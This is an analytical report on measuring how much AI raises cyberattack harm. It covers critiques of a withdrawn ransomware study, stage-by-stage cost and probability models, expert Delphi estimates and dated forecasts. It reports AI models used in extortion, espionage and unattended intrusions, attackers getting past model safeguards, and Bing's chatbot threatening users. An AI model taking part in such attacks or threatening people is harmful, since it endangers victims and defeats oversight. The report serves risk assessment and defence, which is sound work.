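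Siegel and colleagues reached this total by labelling eight ransomware groups as users of AI and counting every attack by those groups. They did not show that AI played a part in each attack. If a group used a chatbot once to translate a message, this method could count hundreds of its attacks as AI-driven.

The result therefore depended on a few labels. LockBit accounted for 815 attacks, so removing its label alone would cut the share from 81% to 52%. In the paper's table of totals, the references for LockBit and three other groups are general overviews by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Removing all four labels would cut the share to 20%. The reference for Akira, which accounted for 314 attacks, is a web page with a prediction of AI-driven attacks in 2025 as its headline, although the paper presents its data as covering 2023 and 2024. Removing Akira's label as well would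 cut the share to 9%.

The claim became stronger as it was restated. The paper's tables refer to attacks by eight "AI-enabled" groups, a label that describes the groups and not how each attack worked. Its title calls the attacks themselves "AI-Driven". Five months later, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 attacks and that criminals were deploying agents able to run whole campaigns by themselves.

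Security researcher Kevin Beaumont then called the paper's findings almost complete nonsense, and Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, mocked its methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Critics also pointed out that the paper cited malware that had been inactive for years, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

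Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont as saying "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". His main evidence was that incident responders keep seeing attackers get in the same ways, such as through stolen passwords and unpatched devices. This is a good reason to doubt that AI ran most of the attacks, but a weaker reason to think that AI gave no help, because an attacker who enters with a stolen password might still have used a model to write scripts or choose victims.

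Even a correct count of attacks by AI users would not have measured uplift. Suppose groups that use AI carry out a share s of all attacks, and AI multiplies the number of attacks they carry out by R. If AI does not change what other groups do, the share of all attacks that would not have happened without it is

s × (1 − 1/R)

If s is 80%, AI would account for none of the attacks when R is 1, about 7% when R is 1.1, and 40% when R is 2. The paper tried to estimate s. Attack records alone are not enough to estimate R, because they do not show how many attacks the same groups would have carried out without AI.

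## Can observed misuse and capability tests be combined in one estimate?

Some researchers have tried to combine attack records and test scores by splitting attacks into stages, estimating how much AI helps with each, and putting the stages back together. Google DeepMind published a method of this kind in March 2025, and a team led by the non-profit SaferAI published a more ambitious one that December. Both methods are useful for judging where AI would help attackers most, but neither yet gives a reliable overall estimate.

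### From 12,000 misuse attempts to 50 tests

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat analysts recorded across more than 20 countries, along with Mandiant's investigations of break-ins and a public list of major incidents. It then selects seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware, zero-day attacks and floods of traffic that knock a service offline. The selection favours attacks that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI.

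Rodriguez and colleagues propose pricing a fixed basket of attacks, much as statisticians price a fixed basket of goods to measure inflation. In their view, the main danger is that AI will lower the cost of the stages whose expense has kept most people from attempting advanced attacks.

To find those stages, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten offensive security specialists at Google about 13 attacks of exceptional impact, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The specialists estimated how much work and money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each stage without AI. The researchers priced the labour at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

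| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the malware or exploit | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Carrying out the final aim, such as theft | 5 | 18% |
| Exploiting the flaw | 4 | 10% |
| Delivering the malware or exploit | 4 | 8% |
| Controlling infected machines remotely | 3 | 6% |
| Installing the malware | 2 | 3% |

With costs at these averages, the same budget would pay for 22% more attacks if AI halved the cost of preparing the malware or exploit, but less than 2% more if AI halved the cost of installation.

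The averages are sensitive to outliers, though. SolarWinds alone raised the average cost of the final stage from $16,500 to $525,000. The 13 attacks were also among the most damaging on record, so they may be a poor guide to how an ordinary phishing gang spends its time.

Rodriguez and colleagues then chose 50 unpublished hacking challenges that tested skills needed at the bottlenecks and gave them to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50, including four of the 28 medium challenges and one of the 12 hard ones. It often made simple syntax errors or retried a failed approach with small changes.

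| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and attribution | 40% |
| Developing malware | 30% |
| Gathering information | 11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6% |

These rates match 6 successes in 15 challenges, 3 in 10, 1 in 9 and 1 in 16. If those are the actual counts, one more success at gathering information would have doubled the success rate for that task.

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that current AI mainly added speed and scale. They also urged testers to pay more attention to stealth, the model's best skill. They considered stealth most relevant to installing malware and controlling machines remotely, but in their survey those stages made up less than a tenth of the average cost of an attack. The model therefore did best where its help would save attackers the least money. Stealth could still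 matter a great deal, because detection can end an attack, but a survey of costs does not measure that benefit.

The plan was to turn such results into a "cost differential score" for each model. The paper instead gives success rates and a heatmap of likely savings. To calculate savings from success rates, testers would also need to know what each attempt costs and how much human work remains when the model fails.

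### Why the hardest stage matters most

A stage can hold attackers back because it is expensive or because it usually fails. In an invented example of the second kind, an attack has three stages in sequence, with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, each given that the previous stage worked. The whole attack therefore succeeds 4.5% of the time.

| What AI changes | Chance that the whole attack succeeds | Compared with no AI |
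|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5% | – |
| Easy stage, from 0.9 to 1.0 | 5% | 1.1 times |
| Hard stage, from 0.1 to 0.2 | 9% | 2 times |
| Hard stage, from 0.1 to 1.0 | 45% | 10 times |

Doubling the chance of success at any stage would double the chance for the whole attack, but the easy stage's chance is already too high to double. If a stage succeeds with probability p, perfect help with it multiplies the attacker's overall chance by 1/p, which is only 1.1 for the easy stage and 10 for the hard one. A model could therefore improve greatly on tests of the easy stage and add almost nothing to the risk.

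Once AI has solved the hard stage, the middle one becomes the bottleneck, so analysts must repeat the exercise as models improve. They also need to know whether an attacker can retry, since a low success rate is a serious obstacle only if failures cost money or alert the victim.

### From benchmark scores to yearly losses

Murray and colleagues extended this approach to estimate harm in dollars. They modelled nine scenarios, from amateurs who redirect company invoices to a leading state's spies stealing weapons designs. For each one, they multiplied the four factors in their general model, with the chance of success split into steps:

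H = N × A × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ) × D

where N is the number of attacking groups, A is attempts per group per year, the p's are the chances of success at each step, and D is the damage per success.

The most detailed scenario involves criminal groups of about ten people who attack companies with revenues of $10 million to $50 million. The criminals break in through a flaw in an internet-facing system, steal data, encrypt files and demand a ransom. The baseline assumes that AI gives them no significant help.

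| Baseline input | Low estimate | Best estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack, allowing for victims who refuse | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The low and high estimates are the 5th and 95th percentiles. Murray and colleagues estimate that an attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, which gives 128 successful attacks and about $102 million in losses a year.

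Much of this baseline comes from threat intelligence, with assumptions to fill the gaps. Murray and colleagues, for example, reached their figure of ten groups by starting with about 700 gangs and individuals who use other criminals' ransomware. They assumed that roughly 200 were groups of the right size and that 40% of those attacked companies of this kind. They then counted 40% of the remainder as both stealing and encrypting data, and 29% of those as getting in through a software flaw. Small changes to each assumption could easily double or halve the result.

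The 6.4% is the product of the success probabilities of nine steps. The hardest step, running malicious code on the victim's machines, has a 50% chance of success, so perfect help with it would only double the overall chance. No step in this scenario is as unlikely to succeed as the 0.1 step in the invented example. AI would have to help with several steps, or increase the number of groups or attempts, to multiply the harm many times over.

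Murray and colleagues then used two benchmarks to connect these inputs to test results: Cybench, which consists of hacking-contest problems, and BountyBench, which uses real vulnerabilities. They ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and asked experts to estimate each input, assuming that attackers had an AI model able to solve a particular task and all the easier ones. For instance, experts might estimate how often a gang would get into a company's network if its AI could solve a given BountyBench task.

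Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their answers. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence in that range. With ten inputs and five benchmark tasks for each, every expert gave 50 sets of estimates per round.

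Experts in the discussion also raised obstacles that no hacking benchmark covers. Some argued that the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation is getting its leaders to accept you. One gang, LockBit, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin.

To combine the answers, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each input from that expert's range, and multiplies the values to get one possible figure for yearly harm. Repeating this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a distribution that shows how uncertain the experts are about average yearly losses.

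### What the model estimated

The human experts covered only the ransomware scenario above. For all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. The simulated experts gave these figures for the same ransomware scenario:

| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
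|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A model that solves every task in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

Solving every task roughly doubles the most likely value. That change is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95th percentile for late-2025 models is about 200 times the 5th.

The small gap between the $103 million estimate and the $102 million baseline does not mean that AI made no difference, because the two were calculated differently. The baseline multiplies the best estimate for each input, while the later figure is the peak of a simulated distribution. When distributions are this lopsided, the two methods can give very different results from the same inputs.

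When averages are used throughout, the best models of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur invoice fraud. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI, and none of the four factors in the formula explained most of the uplift across the scenarios.

In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and top-level espionage, AI appeared to reduce harm. The simulated experts said current tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But they also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. These ranges left out some of the rare, very costly outcomes and so lowered the average, which means at least part of the apparent reduction came from the method.

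The simulated experts were more cautious than the human ones. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attacks, were up to 70% lower. The model multiplies its inputs, which widened the gap, so the increases in total harm based on the human experts' estimates were in places more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate panels of simulated experts, and they would need such an evaluation before anyone relied on them for eight of the nine scenarios.

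The human answers had problems too. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline without it, and another gave the same answer on one input for every benchmark task, regardless of difficulty. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, and they publish them partly so that critics can say which inputs they dispute. That is an advantage over a general claim that risk is "moderate".

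### Shared sources, poor matches and old models

An estimate that combines threat reports with tests can look better supported than it is if the same information is counted twice. Murray and colleagues began their list of attack types with the seven that Rodriguez and colleagues had drawn from Google's data. They also made no allowance for safeguards, citing Anthropic's report on the 2025 espionage campaign as evidence that determined attackers can get past them. The experts presumably read such reports too. If they expect little uplift because the reports describe mostly productivity gains, their low estimates are not independent evidence that the reports are right.

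Shared reading also makes a panel less informative than its size suggests. If nine experts' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging their answers is only as accurate as averaging the answers of 1.8 independent experts. DeepMind's survey may have a similar problem, since all ten of its specialists worked at Google.

The benchmarks are a poor match for some of the attack steps. Murray and colleagues linked ransom negotiation to Cybench partly because it has cryptography tasks, though skill at cryptography is weak evidence of skill at bargaining. They concede that neither benchmark is ideal for negotiation or for movement through a network. A reply in *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, calls the use of just two benchmarks "probably the main limitation". The reply, apparently from a team member, says the team is adding cyber ranges, incident trackers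 and other evidence.

A critic in the same discussion doubts that the steps help at all and would ask experts directly about the outcome. This could well give a more accurate overall estimate, because errors compound across steps and experts may know things about a model that no benchmark captures. But a direct estimate would not show which stage to defend or which assumption to check. Researchers could ask for both kinds of estimate and investigate when they differ widely.

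More benchmarks also can't simply be added to an average. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) warns that different measures of cyber capability do not share a common scale and do not give the probability of a real incident. Someone still has to judge what each score means for each stage.

Both methods also become outdated quickly. The "best models of late 2025" in the ransomware estimates solved 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. The method cannot distinguish between models that solve every task in these benchmarks.

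Even the relative strengths of AI models can reverse. In the 2025 tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best at stealth and worst at exploiting flaws. In Irregular's 2026 tests, GPT-6 Astra was much better at exploiting flaws than at evasion. The tasks differed, but a defender who still relied on the 2025 results could be preparing for the wrong stage of an attack.

### What came after in 2026

Later researchers have mostly narrowed the question or changed the baseline. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a July 2026 report by John Halstead and Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI, focuses on worms (malware that spreads by itself) that damage data. It combines past cases with a model of attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage. The model suggests that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits, such worms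 would plausibly cause billions of dollars in extra damage a year.

Halstead and Righetti also ran a pilot survey of security experts and skilled forecasters. When respondents assumed that the capability was widely available, their median estimate of yearly worm damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Only tests can settle whether that assumption holds, so the report recommends that AI companies test for this capability.

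*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates harm across several types of attack. It calculates that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would enable $67.9 billion of harm if it were available through a public interface. The paper treats additional attacks as a fraction of those that already happen, so its estimate depends heavily on how much harm cybercrime causes now. It tests baselines from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Moving from the lowest to the highest would multiply the estimated harm by ten, even if capability test scores and everything else stayed the same.

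Rare disasters are even harder to estimate because there may be no past case to start from. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a study by Matthew van der Merwe of attacks on the US power grid that would cut off power to about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is some 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Threat reports can show how attackers have entered such systems, but they cannot show how often an attack of this size would occur, because none has ever happened.

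A workshop report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), concludes that established methods for estimating cyber risk cannot trace how a particular AI capability makes a particular attack possible. Those methods assume human attackers whose abilities change slowly. The stage-by-stage models are meant to connect capabilities to attacks, but for now that connection is based mostly on expert opinion.

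### Which evidence can supply which input

Some inputs can come only from threat reports, including investigations of victims' systems, and others only from tests.

| Input | Source | Why the other source cannot supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks, whom they choose and how often | Threat reports | Testers choose the task and the target |
| How many attackers use AI, and for which stages | Threat reports | A test shows ability, not adoption |
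| Damage to real victims | Threat reports | A simulated network has no customers or patients |
| Success rate under known conditions, with every failure counted | Tests | Attackers hide their failures, and victims miss many of them |
| Abilities of a model that attackers do not yet have | Tests | Analysts have no misuse to observe |
| Effect of changing only the model, the budget or the safeguards | Tests | In real attacks, many things change at once |

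*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also distinguishes practical hacking tasks, which can show whether a model can create new or expert-level attacks, from question-and-answer tests, which show how broad and deep its knowledge is.

Better data on observed misuse would improve the models. Anthropic's data on 832 banned accounts use the same categories as Murray and colleagues' steps, so modellers could compare their assumptions with what those attackers asked for. Anthropic's analysts also question the common belief that an attacker's technical sophistication is a good guide to the risk they pose. This casts doubt on Murray and colleagues' method of sorting attackers by the level of operation they can manage.

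Adoption shows how the two kinds of evidence fit together. Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI. Suppose instead that a share a of attackers use it, that it multiplies the harm they do by R, and that users and non-users would otherwise do equal harm. Total harm is then multiplied by

1 + a × (R − 1)

If tests and expert judgement suggest that R is 3, and threat reports suggest that 20% of attackers use AI in this way, total harm rises by 40%. If the true share is 60% because many attackers use models that no company monitors, total harm rises by 120%. With 20% adoption, R would have to be 7 to produce the same increase, so in this example the uncertainty about adoption matters as much as a large error in R.

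Neither source directly supplies R. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that analysts can rarely use incident and threat-intelligence data to attribute a trend to AI with confidence. Randomised trials can measure parts of R for volunteers on set tasks, but not for a ransomware gang or a spy agency.

The no-AI baseline is also getting harder to update. Murray and colleagues could use statistics from a period when they thought few attackers relied on AI. The baseline needs updating because attackers' methods, ransom payments and defences keep changing, but new statistics increasingly cover attackers who already use AI. Modellers must either keep the old baseline or estimate what today's attackers would do without the AI tools they now use routinely.

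## How much warning has each kind of evidence given?

Threat reports and capability tests could still be useful as warnings, even though neither measures uplift well. A useful warning has to come early enough for people to act and be right often enough that they keep paying attention. For three of the four capabilities compared here, a public demonstration came seven to 27 months before the first reported attack, and for the fourth it came after.

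### From demonstration to attack

The table pairs the first clear public demonstration of each capability with the first clear public report of its use in an attack.

| Capability | First shown in tests or research | First reported in an attack | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a known flaw | April 2024: an agent works from published descriptions of flaws | July 2026: JadePuffer | 27 months |
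| Finding a zero-day | November 2024: Google's Big Sleep | May 2026: criminal groups' login exploit | 18 months |
| Running a multi-step intrusion | April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview finishes a 32-step cyber range | August 2025: data extortion with Claude Code | −8 months |
| Running one unattended | April 2026: the same test | November 2026: exploit_agent | 7 months |

Each delay depends on what counts as a demonstration and what counts as an attack. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) summarises the 2024 research on known flaws, in which one agent exploited a substantial share of a small set of real flaws when researchers gave it their public descriptions. The other models and scanners in the study failed. JadePuffer is the earliest attack in which investigators clearly saw an agent use a known flaw. Claude probably exploited some flaws in the espionage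 campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, and counting that case would cut the delay to 19 months.

The warning about zero-days was much shorter for anyone who dismissed Big Sleep's 2024 discovery of a single flaw and waited for stronger proof. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic alarmed the security industry by announcing that Claude Mythos had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, as CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes. Less than five weeks later, Google reported a criminal zero-day that AI had probably helped to find.

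The multi-step intrusion has a negative delay because the model had to finish all 32 steps of the cyber range alone, while the extortionist of 2025 could step in whenever Claude got stuck. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this division of labour as the usual one, with people breaking an operation into manageable pieces and intervening when the AI makes a mistake. Testers who wait for a model to complete an attack unaided will therefore tend to give warning late. Testing a person and a model together would give earlier warning, but it is slower and more expensive.

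The test and the attack in the last row don't match well either. In the range, the model AISI tested began inside an undefended network, whereas the software Google documented in November got into websites from outside. Koch also cites research from February 2024 in which agents hacked vulnerable websites by themselves in controlled settings. Measuring from that research would lengthen the delay from seven months to 33.

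The first reported attack is also not the first attack. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*, dates a fast agent-run case, apparently the six-hour credential theft, to the second quarter of the year, although Google did not publish it until September. Test results can also be late, since developers may know what a model can do for some time before they announce it. The true delay is

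true delay = published delay − reporting lag for the attack + publication lag for the test

If the criminals had used AI to find their zero-day three months before Google's report, and Google had known about Big Sleep's flaw for one month before announcing it, the true delay would be 16 months instead of 18. Earlier attacks that nobody detected would shorten it further, by an unknown amount.

The two older demonstrations have the longest delays, but the table would tend to show that pattern even if delays were not shrinking, because it includes only capabilities that have already appeared in attacks. A capability that testers first demonstrated in April 2026 could be included by December only if the delay was eight months or less. The table also leaves out capabilities that attackers will never use, so readers can't use it to estimate how often a test result turns out to be a false alarm.

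### How dated forecasts turned out

Demonstrations show only what has already become possible. Some organisations have also published forecasts with dates, which can be checked.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024 | More advanced uses of AI in attacks unlikely before 2025 | Correct, as far as anyone has reported |
| NCSC, January 2024 | AI almost certain to increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Attacks increased, but AI's effect on the total is unproven |
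| NCSC, January 2024 | No help for less-skilled attackers in moving through networks | Probably too low |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely to 2027 | Unattended break-ins reported, though not clearly advanced ones |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber time horizon doubling every 8 months, if extended | Too slow |
| AISI, February 2026 | Doubling every 4.7 months, if extended | Too slow by April |
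| Google, November 2025 | AI to become a standard weapon for attackers in 2026 | Supported, but not measured |

The NCSC's analysts use the UK government's probability scale, on which "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25% to 35% and "almost certain" means at least 95%. If they call ten events unlikely, about three should happen. One of them happening is therefore weak evidence of bad forecasting, but it would be much stronger evidence if an event they called "almost certain" didn't happen.

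#### The NCSC's 2024 assessment

The NCSC's 2024 forecast was good on timing, since nobody has reported an advanced use of AI in an attack before 2025. It was less accurate about who would benefit. The NCSC judged that sophisticated uses were highly likely to remain restricted to groups with good training data, expertise in both AI and hacking, and money, though it allowed that these requirements might become less important as models spread. In most of the prominent cases since then, the attackers used a model somebody else had built and did no training themselves. The FortiGate attacker, whose skills Amazon rated as low to medium, began breaking into firewalls on 11 January 2026, just inside the two-year forecast period.

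Of the predictions of danger discussed here, the confident forecast about volume and impact comes closest to one that did not come true on time. The *International AI Safety Report* came out in February 2026, days after the forecast's two-year period ended. It cites a 32% rise in identity-based attacks in the first half of 2025 and an 87% rise over a year in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations. It says AI very likely contributed to the increase in phishing and impersonation, but that its contribution to data and credential theft was limited and probably secondary to other causes. It describes AI's effect on the overall scale and severity of attacks as uncertain.

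Attacks had therefore increased as predicted, but nobody could show that AI had increased the total. The NCSC had written that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI. That standard is too easy to meet, because all three can rise for other reasons. A stricter standard would require evidence that AI caused a rise in total harm, and by that standard the forecast is still unconfirmed nearly a year after its deadline.

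Some other warnings were also premature. The withdrawn MIT ransomware paper cited a web page that had predicted AI-driven attacks for 2025. A few occurred that year, including the extortion and espionage campaigns, but Mandiant's investigators did not consider 2025 the year when AI became the direct cause of breaches.

#### The NCSC's 2025 assessment

Google's November case may contradict the NCSC's 2025 forecast, depending on what counts as "advanced". The exploit_agent system was noisy and attacked flaws that vendors had already fixed, which suggests it was not advanced. But the NCSC also wrote that "skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop", and the system found flaws and broke in without a human in the loop.

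The same assessment also described almost exactly what happened. The NCSC thought it almost certain that skilled attackers would keep experimenting with automating parts of an attack, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It expected AI to shorten the time between a flaw being disclosed and being exploited, and to increase attacks on unpatched systems. A company that read only the word "unlikely" might have done nothing, but preparing for those specific changes would have left it reasonably well prepared for exploit_agent.

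#### AISI's trend estimates

AISI says its fitted curve is not a prediction, so it is unfair to judge it as a failed forecast. But people who plan with the curve are using it as a forecast, and both estimates would have led them to expect slower progress than occurred. Actual progress overtook the later estimate within about two months. That estimate was right that capabilities were rising, which is probably enough for deciding whether to prepare, but its pace was too slow for deciding how soon.

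#### What analysts had not yet seen

Threat analysts mostly described what they had not yet seen, rather than forecasting when they would see it. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was still describing productivity gains. In April, Google's Sandra Joyce said that fully agentic, mass-scale attacks had not been widely observed, according to *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026). In September, the company's analysts said they had not seen a fully autonomous attack. Google announced one ten weeks later, nine months after the February statement and less than seven months after Joyce's.

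All three statements may have been accurate when Google's analysts made them. Joyce's is arguably still accurate, since one unattended system is not a mass-scale attack. But "not yet" is equally reassuring whether the event is ten weeks or ten years away, so it is little help to anyone who needs time to prepare.

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, autonomous attacks remained limited because AI systems could not reliably carry out long sequences, lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors. Two months later, Mythos Preview finished the 32-step range. In this case the tests gave useful warning, because they showed that these weaknesses were disappearing seven months before Google reported an unattended attack.

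Google's security staff made a bolder forecast in November 2025, that attackers would fully embrace AI during 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Google Cloud report warns of AI-driven cyberattacks and global extortion surge*, 2025). Ten months later, Google's John Hultquist said that all threat actors could be assumed to use AI, which supports the forecast but comes from the company that made it. The forecast was also only partly a prediction, because it rested on trends Google was already seeing, as Greenberg (2025) explained in *Preparing for Threats to Come*. The next day, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced a "new operational phase" of AI misuse.

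In a forecast for 2026 to 2028, Koch predicted that criminal services packaging agent-run attacks, and a wider group of attackers running multi-step campaigns, were 18 to 36 months away. That may prove too cautious, because by November 2026 attackers were already using free agent frameworks against several sectors, although analysts had seen little sign of packaged criminal services.

In this small record, AI capabilities mostly arrived sooner than forecast, while forecasts of how much AI would harm victims were either premature or impossible to verify. There are too few cases to say how reliable any forecaster is. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found the same shortage of forecasts with known outcomes in predictions of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work.

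### The argument for acting on trends

The *International AI Safety Report* calls the problem an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change from month to month, while evidence about their effects comes slowly. Governments that act early may lock in measures that are ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't settle which mistake is worse.

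Supporters of early action say waiting is the worse mistake for defences that take a long time to build. Suppose a hospital group needs 12 months to replace computers that no longer get security fixes, and attackers start using a new capability seven months after a test reveals it. The hospitals are exposed for five months if they begin at the time of the test, but for at least 12 if they wait until analysts report the first attack.

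Defenders have more time if attacks spread slowly. If criminals take another year after the first report to reach hospitals, the hospitals can wait for that report and still finish their defences in time. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how long a defence takes to build and how quickly attacks spread once one group has succeeded. A company can install an urgent fix in days, but it may need years to replace old industrial equipment.

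Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) add in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the available evidence is biased, so a government that acts only on established harm will systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023. Researchers also find some harms much easier to measure than others. A good safety record can be misleading too, since the space shuttle Challenger exploded after nine successful launches.

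In the paper's central argument, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning the release of a certain kind of model. Process rules govern the procedures developers follow, for example by requiring them to test for risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

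A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking if the chance that it is needed is greater than C/L. If the loss is $50 million, a reporting rule that costs $1 million is worthwhile at a probability above 2%, while a restriction that costs $40 million needs a probability above 80%. People who disagree widely about the danger can therefore still agree on the reporting rule. In practice, the rule would only reduce the loss, so its threshold would be somewhat higher.

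Casper and colleagues also compare some calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. They note that a well-known article on evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the commercial affiliations of five of its 17 authors. This is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it is not much of an argument about hacking, because a person with a financial interest in waiting may still be right that the evidence is weak. The comparison also leaves out that doctors had already linked smoking to large numbers of deaths by the mid-1960s, whereas nobody has yet shown how much AI has added to the harm from cyberattacks.

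Sarma and colleagues suggest that the timing of action should depend on the type of decision. They would let governments respond to workforce changes as they appear in the labour market, but say safety and security measures should respond to new capabilities, judged by whether those capabilities change the balance between attackers and defenders. They point out that military planners prepare for a crisis without first agreeing on its probability.

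Some leading AI developers take a similar approach in their if-then frameworks, which TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans* presents as an answer to the evidence dilemma. How well these frameworks work depends on the quality of their tests. A model may reach a threshold based on what it can do alone only after criminals have begun using it with human help, as the multi-step row of the table shows.

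### The argument for waiting for observed harm

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known case against planning from test scores. It distinguishes progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve in months, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity.

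They argue that benchmarks measure methods, and that people mistake the results for evidence of practical usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but that is weak evidence of whether it can practise law. They also cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its developer had trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which normally happens after the diagnosis. Hacking tests can have similar hidden flaws, such as including vulnerabilities that the model saw in training.

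Narayanan and Kapoor also object to basing policy on estimated probabilities of disaster. An insurer can use records of past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds. Catastrophic AI risks have no comparable set of past cases, so the estimates are personal judgements that can differ by a factor of ten or more. Their objection would undermine the cost calculation above for any expensive measure.

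A further objection is that a trend line has no natural limit. Starting from Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes and doubling every 4.7 months, the line reaches about a working year after five years and more than 6,000 working years after ten. Nobody knows what a hacking task of that length would be. If someone extends the line far enough, it will seem to justify preparing for any attack and won't help them choose between attacks, whereas requiring observed harm sets a limit.

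Security practitioners worry more about distraction. Ten days after Anthropic's announcement, Elze (2026) wrote in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* that the model is "legitimately impressive" and that anyone who disagrees is in denial. But he complained that half the industry "suddenly forgets how organizations actually get compromised". Kevin Beaumont and Mandiant's investigators had made similar points about the 2025 attacks. A company with a limited budget may do better to replace weak passwords than to buy a product that promises protection from autonomous AI.

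Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them, before people are harmed. They oppose restricting AI based on speculative forecasts. They argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or phishing, so the main defences have to be outside the model, in email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training. Restrictions could also deprive defenders of tools while determined attackers build their own.

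### How each side can reply after 2026

Events in 2026 weakened the argument from slow adoption, at least for crime. The delays in the table range from seven to 27 months, rather than decades. Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from areas such as medicine, where mistakes have serious consequences and regulators insist on safety. Criminals don't answer to a safety regulator, and other people usually suffer for their mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report* makes the same point about critical services, where the lack of standard quality checks slows defenders but not attackers.

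They could fairly answer that a first case is not widespread adoption. Electricity had its first customers long before it changed most factories. Four early cases show that some attackers adopt new methods quickly, but not how many do or how much more harm they cause. The November attack also fits the essay's view that familiar defences still work, because owners who had installed the fixes were protected against the flaws it used.

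Supporters of acting on trends can answer the charge of distraction by pointing to what they recommend. After its Mythos tests, AISI advised investing in strong security baselines now, which for most organisations means taking the same precautions Elze and Beaumont want. The trend matters because it changes how quickly organisations have to take them. Installing fixes once a month was a tolerable risk when attackers needed weeks to write an exploit. A company that waited for reports of harm before speeding up its updates would have been too late for the PaperCut campaign, which was under way within days of the flaws' disclosure.

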